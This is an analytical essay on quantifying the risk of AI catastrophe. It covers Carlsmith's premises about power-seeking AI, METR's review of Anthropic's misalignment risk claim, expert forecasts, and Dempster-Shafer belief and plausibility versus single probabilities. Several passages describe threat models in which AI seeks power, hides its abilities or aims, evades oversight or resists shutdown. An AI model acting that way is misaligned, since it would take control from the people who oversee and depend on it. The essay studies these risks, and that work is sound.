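| Making them safe is much harder than making ones that merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
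| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's premises make his reasoning much easier to criticise than a bare estimate of 5% would be. A reader who disagrees only with the probability of the third premise can replace it and recalculate the estimate. His argument doesn't require a list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and he doesn't give one, although the premises may look like such a list because they resemble the steps in a reactor's event tree.

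Carlsmith's premise that some AI systems will seek power and do great damage is true if any system does so by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. In a reactor model, "emergency power is lost" also covers many possibilities, but engineers can break it down into generators, fuel and maintenance, each with an operating record. Carlsmith's premise has no such parts, so its 65% is a single judgment about all the possibilities together.

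Small changes to the probabilities of the premises change the product a lot. Raising each of the first five by a fifth, so that 40% becomes 48%, for example, increases the product to about 13%, and lowering each by a fifth reduces it to 1.7%. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish 40% from 48% for the claim that AI will take nearly all power from humanity.

The 5% estimate also covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI by 2070. Terrorists could use AI to make a disease, or governments' automated weapons could start a nuclear war, without these premises being true. So even if all six probabilities were exactly right, the overall risk from AI could be higher than 5%.

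### Hubinger's two judgments

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him. Common Dreams reported that Hubinger said the risk from present models was low, but that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade.

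The two judgments are consistent because they concern different systems. A constant risk of about 1.05% a year adds up to 10% over ten years. If the risk in the first year is only 0.1%, the other nine years must average almost 1.2% a year. Someone who accepts both of Hubinger's judgments must therefore think most of the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his words as a greater than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which allows about four years instead of his ten. Shendruk's main complaint, that no data support the figure, is fair for the ten-year judgment but applies less to Hubinger's judgment of present models, which people can test.

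### What METR could check

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

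METR's reason partly avoids the problem with open-ended lists. An investigator who can show that a model cannot plan over long periods or hide its actions does not need to list every catastrophe the model might cause, because almost all of them require those abilities. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, and names long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown among the abilities that AI would have to improve.

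The argument that a model poses little risk because it lacks certain abilities holds only while those abilities are missing, and it depends on tests that bring out what the model can really do. When a new model passes the tests, the argument fails all at once, and the company has to rely on its safeguards and on evidence about the model's aims, which METR found to be weaker parts of Anthropic's case. The low rating for July 2026 is therefore reasonable on the evidence METR had, but it is a poor guide to the rating for a model released two years later.

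### Matching evidence to the question

A question about AI risk can be narrowed by date, system, assumed capability or type of harm. Each restriction changes what evidence is relevant.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic's models of July 2026 cause a catastrophe through misalignment? | Tests of their abilities, records of their behaviour, attempts to get past safeguards | Whether the tests would reveal a model that hides its abilities or aims |
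| Will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030? | Results so far and the trend in them | Whether the trend will continue |
| How much would rapid AI progress add to cybercrime losses by 2031? | Past losses and studies of how much AI helps attackers | How criminals and companies will adapt |
| Will AI kill all humans by 2036? | Trends in capability and in methods for controlling AI | What future systems will do, and whether people could stop them |
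| Will AI ever cause extinction or permanent disempowerment? | The same, but much less of it is relevant | Almost everything |

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel several questions from the middle of this range. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in 2022 the experts had expected faster progress on the benchmark questions. It will be clear within a few years which group was closest, but no group's estimate of extinction can be checked in this way.

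The panel also narrows questions by assuming a particular pace of AI progress. The median forecasts in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* imply that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52% higher if AI improves rapidly than if it improves slowly. Only one of these futures will occur, so nobody will observe the difference. But researchers can check the forecast for the future that does occur and find out whether the experts reasoned about the right causes.

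Estimates can also appear to disagree because they rest on different assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models companies racing to build AI, uses the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of catastrophe if development proceeds at full speed. As a more cautious case, it also uses 25%, a forecasting group's estimate of the probability of an AI takeover by 2100. Neither figure contradicts the survey medians of 5% to 10%, which are not conditional on any particular speed. In the model, replacing a race with a common safety rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the starting figure is 75%, but by only 21 if it is 25%.

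It is harder to notice that a forecast rules out very little when it is stated in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Christiano thought a takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The short period makes his warning more useful than one about the distant future, because it concerns systems that companies are building now and that others could examine. But a year without a takeover would be very weak evidence against his estimate if "meaningful risk" meant 2%, and somewhat stronger evidence if it meant 40%.

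Risk estimates for individual AI models cannot be added up in advance to give the risk over a decade. If companies release 30 major models over ten years, and reviewers correctly put the risk from each at 0.1%, the total is about 3%. But reviewers can make such a judgment only once a model exists and they can test it. Anyone estimating the total in 2026 must guess the ratings of models that don't exist yet, and how the world will have changed by the time they appear.

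## A 2026 proposal to report belief and plausibility instead of one probability

In May 2026 Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed that policymakers asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book, can turn the answers about evidence into numbers.

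### A die with three unseen sides

Suppose someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one of the six sides is known to have a star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could all have stars too. A reasonable probability estimate is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

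Lohn puts this information into a triplet, [C, N, I]. For a catastrophe, C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

belief = C, plausibility = C + I = 1 − N, probability = C / (C + N).

The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star and belief in a blank add up to only 1/2, whereas the probabilities of two opposite outcomes always add up to 1. Beliefs also add up to less than 1 when a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone. The accusation supports an 80% belief in guilt but not a 20% belief in innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have named the right person.

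### Two ways to reach 25%

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25%. An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant, so belief and plausibility are both 25% and the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance. More research would not change the estimate, and a policymaker can decide right away whether a 25% risk is acceptable. With the second triplet, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. The expert has very little evidence either way, so research could move the estimate almost anywhere, and the policymaker has good reason to fund it before relying on the 25%.

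The two triplets both give 25% only because the formula ignores I. If the analyst instead divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the second triplet gives about 50%. The "plausibility transformation" in the R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which divides each outcome's plausibility by the sum of the plausibilities, also gives about 50%. Lohn suggests that some experts who say 25% may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], but his formula turns that triplet into a probability of 100% because it includes no evidence against a catastrophe.

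Triplets can still help show what people disagree about. In the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, if the concerned group's triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the sceptics' was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then have disagreed only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. He doesn't think this is what happened, because the two groups also gave different arguments about the danger itself, but nobody asked them the questions that would have settled it.

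### Dempster's rule

Suppose expert A gives the triplet [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] and expert B gives [0.05, 0.85, 0.1]. To combine the triplets, the analyst multiplies each number in A's by each number in B's.

| | B: catastrophe, 0.05 | B: no catastrophe, 0.85 | B: ignorance, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.2 | 0.01, catastrophe | 0.17, conflict | 0.02, catastrophe |
| A: no catastrophe, 0.3 | 0.015, conflict | 0.255, no catastrophe | 0.03, no catastrophe |
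| A: ignorance, 0.5 | 0.025, catastrophe | 0.425, no catastrophe | 0.05, ignorance |

Where one expert is ignorant, the product counts toward the other's view. The products add up to 0.055 for catastrophe, 0.71 for no catastrophe, 0.05 for ignorance and 0.185 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other three totals by 1 − 0.185 = 0.815 so that they add up to 1. The combined belief in catastrophe is 0.055 / 0.815, about 6.7%, and its combined plausibility is (0.055 + 0.05) / 0.815, about 12.9%.

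The combined range lies entirely below the range from A's evidence alone, which ran from 20% belief to 70% plausibility. B has more influence because B admits to less ignorance, which would be right if B knew more. But experts are commonly overconfident, and this rule gives overconfident experts more weight, whereas the test questions on Montserrat gave them less. If the analyst thinks B is only 50% reliable and moves half of B's certainty into ignorance, the combined range becomes 14% to 44%.

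Lohn also describes an alternative, Yager's rule, which adds the conflict to ignorance instead of discarding it. For A and B, it gives a belief of 5.5% and a plausibility of 29%.

### Zadeh's two doctors

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson (2002) retell his example in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a brain tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, and the product of their beliefs in it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and divides by 0.0001, so belief in a brain tumour becomes 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

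Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a weight of exactly zero, and if both were right, a tumour would be the only possibility left. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) calls Shafer's 1984 answer to Zadeh convincing in a footnote. On the R Project page, assuming that at least one doctor is right, instead of both, gives a sensible result. Reassigning a tenth of each doctor's weight to "don't know" also works. Belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, and meningitis and concussion get about 47% each.

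That remedy fails when there are only two possible outcomes, as in the triplets for AI risk. If one expert gives [0.99, 0.01, 0] and the other gives [0.01, 0.99, 0], Dempster's rule combines them into [0.5, 0.5, 0]. A policymaker would see a 50% risk and no ignorance, as for a fair coin, although the experts contradict each other almost completely. Treating each expert as 90% reliable only widens this to a range of 48% to 52%. With the same adjustment, Yager's rule gives a range of 10% to 90%, which describes what the policymaker knows much better.

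Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argue that analysts may combine two sources only if both could be describing the same cases without contradiction. Experts A and B fail this test. Imagine 100 possible futures. A is certain that 20 of them contain a catastrophe, while B is certain that 85 do not, which leaves only 15 in which B thinks one is possible. In at least five futures, then, A is certain of a catastrophe and B is certain there is none, so at least one of the experts is wrong. The analyst should find out why they disagree before combining their answers, but the range "6.7% to 12.9%" does not show that they contradict each other.

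### Ten experts and one article

Dempster's rule also assumes that the experts' evidence is independent. Suppose ten experts have read the same article and nothing else, and each gives the triplet [0.2, 0.3, 0.5]. Together they know no more than one of them does. But if the analyst combines all ten triplets with the rule, ignorance falls from 50% to less than 1%, and the range from belief to plausibility shrinks from 20%–70% to 20%–21%.

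AI researchers read many of the same papers and argue with one another online, so their evidence overlaps heavily. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two experts, the analyst takes the square root of the product of their C values, does the same for N and I, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If every expert gives the same triplet, the pooled result is that triplet, however many experts there are. Pooling A and B this way gives a belief of 12% and a plausibility of 39%.

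| Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Yager's rule | 5.5% | 29% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 12% | 39% |

Real experts share only some of their evidence, so none of the three methods fits them exactly. Lohn calls the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming.

### Measuring ignorance

To fill in the triplet, Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information an expert has. For the die, the answer is one half, because three of its six sides are visible. But the triplet is meant for risks with open-ended inputs, where ignorance is hardest to measure. Nobody knows how many "sides" there are, so an expert cannot tell whether 60% or 99.6% of the information is missing.

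Combined estimates can differ greatly depending on how much of the experts' doubt is ignorance and how much is confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, belief and plausibility are both about 4%.

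Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, try to "quantify the unknowable", and that they might be less accurate because analysts have more practice with probabilities. He thinks it helps that both words are already familiar, but the everyday meaning of "plausible" could mislead people. A catastrophe with a plausibility of 99.7% sounds nearly certain, when the figure may only mean that little evidence exists against it. Any unstudied danger would score as high. Lohn expects that such alarming numbers may lead to more aggressive policy, but a high plausibility that comes from ignorance is a better argument for research than for an expensive restriction.

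His two questions are useful even without the arithmetic, because they require an expert to describe the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. A policymaker can then examine that evidence, which isn't possible with only an estimate of 25%.

### The Bayesian case for one number

Many Bayesians would reply that people who have to act can't avoid using a probability, whatever they report. For example, someone who would pay at most $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens is treating the event as 45% likely. A single decision shows only that the person's probability is above or below some threshold, but consistent answers to many such offers would determine its value.

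Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that someone who refuses to settle on one number can pass up money. In his example, a person whose probability for rain tomorrow is the whole range from 10% to 80% hears in advance about two bets, offered one after the other.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

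Bet A is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one of them. But both thresholds lie inside the person's range, so either bet seems optional and the person may refuse both, giving up a guaranteed $5. The person could avoid this by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range, since evidence too vague to support a probability of 45% is also too vague to support paying exactly $45 for the ticket.

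### Replies from defenders of ranges

Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities represent a person's opinion with a set of probabilities instead of one. The triplet is closely related because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, belief in Dempster-Shafer theory is always the lower limit of some such set.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and other critics found a decision rule that escapes Elga's argument. Under this rule, people judge each option by its lowest expected value over the range and take their later choices into account. Someone who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because the two together guarantee $5. Someone who has refused bet A will also refuse bet B, because bet B alone has an expected loss of $7.50 if the probability of rain is 10%. Accepting bet A therefore leads to a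 certain $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the person accepts both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted this but pointed out that the same rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid learning relevant information.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend ranges more directly by arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They think a reasonable rule may permit people to refuse both bets. That is hard to accept when the person knows about both bets in advance and cares only about money. In an online discussion of Elga's paper, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, one reader gave a more natural defence, saying they would decline a bet on either of two unknown sports teams but take both bets if together they guaranteed a profit. People can therefore keep a range as long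 as they consider connected decisions together.

Defenders also deny that one probability can express every reasonable set of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which implies that they think the probability of blue is below 1/3. Many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which implies that they think it is above 1/3. No single probability fits both choices, so a strict Bayesian will call them irrational, but a wish to avoid unknown odds explains them.

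Wide ranges have a serious problem of their own, because someone who starts from complete ignorance can't learn from evidence. Suppose a new finding is ten times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not. A range of 1% to 15% moves up to between 9% and 64%. A range of 0% to 100% does not move, because every probability in it can still be reached from some starting probability. The range for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] moves from between 0.1% and 99.7% to between 1% and almost 100%, so even strong evidence leaves a policymaker nearly as uncertain as before.

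The Bayesian argument is good advice for making consistent decisions, but it is not evidence for any particular probability. An official who always acts as if the risk were 1% can be as consistent as one who always acts as if it were 10%.

### A decision across a range

A policymaker can also do without triplets and combination rules by asking for a range and checking how each policy performs across it. Suppose experts put the chance of an AI-assisted disaster between 1% and 15%, and the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. A testing programme would cost $2 billion and prevent 40% of such disasters. A halt to some kinds of AI development would cost $50 billion and prevent 90%. If p is the probability of the disaster without either policy, the expected losses in billions of dollars are

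nothing: 1,000 × p; testing: 2 + 600 × p; halt: 50 + 100 × p.

| Policy | Loss if p is 1% | Loss if p is 5% | Loss if p is 15% | Largest excess over the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 50 | 150 | 85 |
| Testing | 8 | 32 | 92 | 27 |
| Halt | 51 | 55 | 65 | 43 |

Testing is better than doing nothing whenever p is above 0.5%, which is true across the whole range. Halting is better than testing only if p is above 9.6%. That threshold lies inside the range, so the range alone is not enough to choose between halting and testing.

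One rule for choosing a policy that does well across the range is to minimize how much more it could cost than the best policy. Testing could cost up to $27 billion more and a halt up to $43 billion more, so this rule selects testing. A policymaker who wants to limit the loss in the worst case would choose the halt instead, because at a probability of 15% the halt loses $65 billion and testing loses $92 billion. The first rule would also select the halt if the upper end of the range were 20% instead of 15%, because testing could then cost $52 billion more than the best policy. The experts may have no better evidence for 15% than for 20%.

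For this decision, a triplet of [0.01, 0.85, 0.14] would give the policymaker the same 1% and 15% as the range. Dempster-Shafer theory mainly adds rules for combining experts' estimates, and those rules are its least reliable part. The policymaker can use the threshold to make Lohn's two questions more specific, asking what evidence suggests that the risk is above 9.6% and what evidence suggests that it is below. The experts can answer both questions without agreeing on a single probability.
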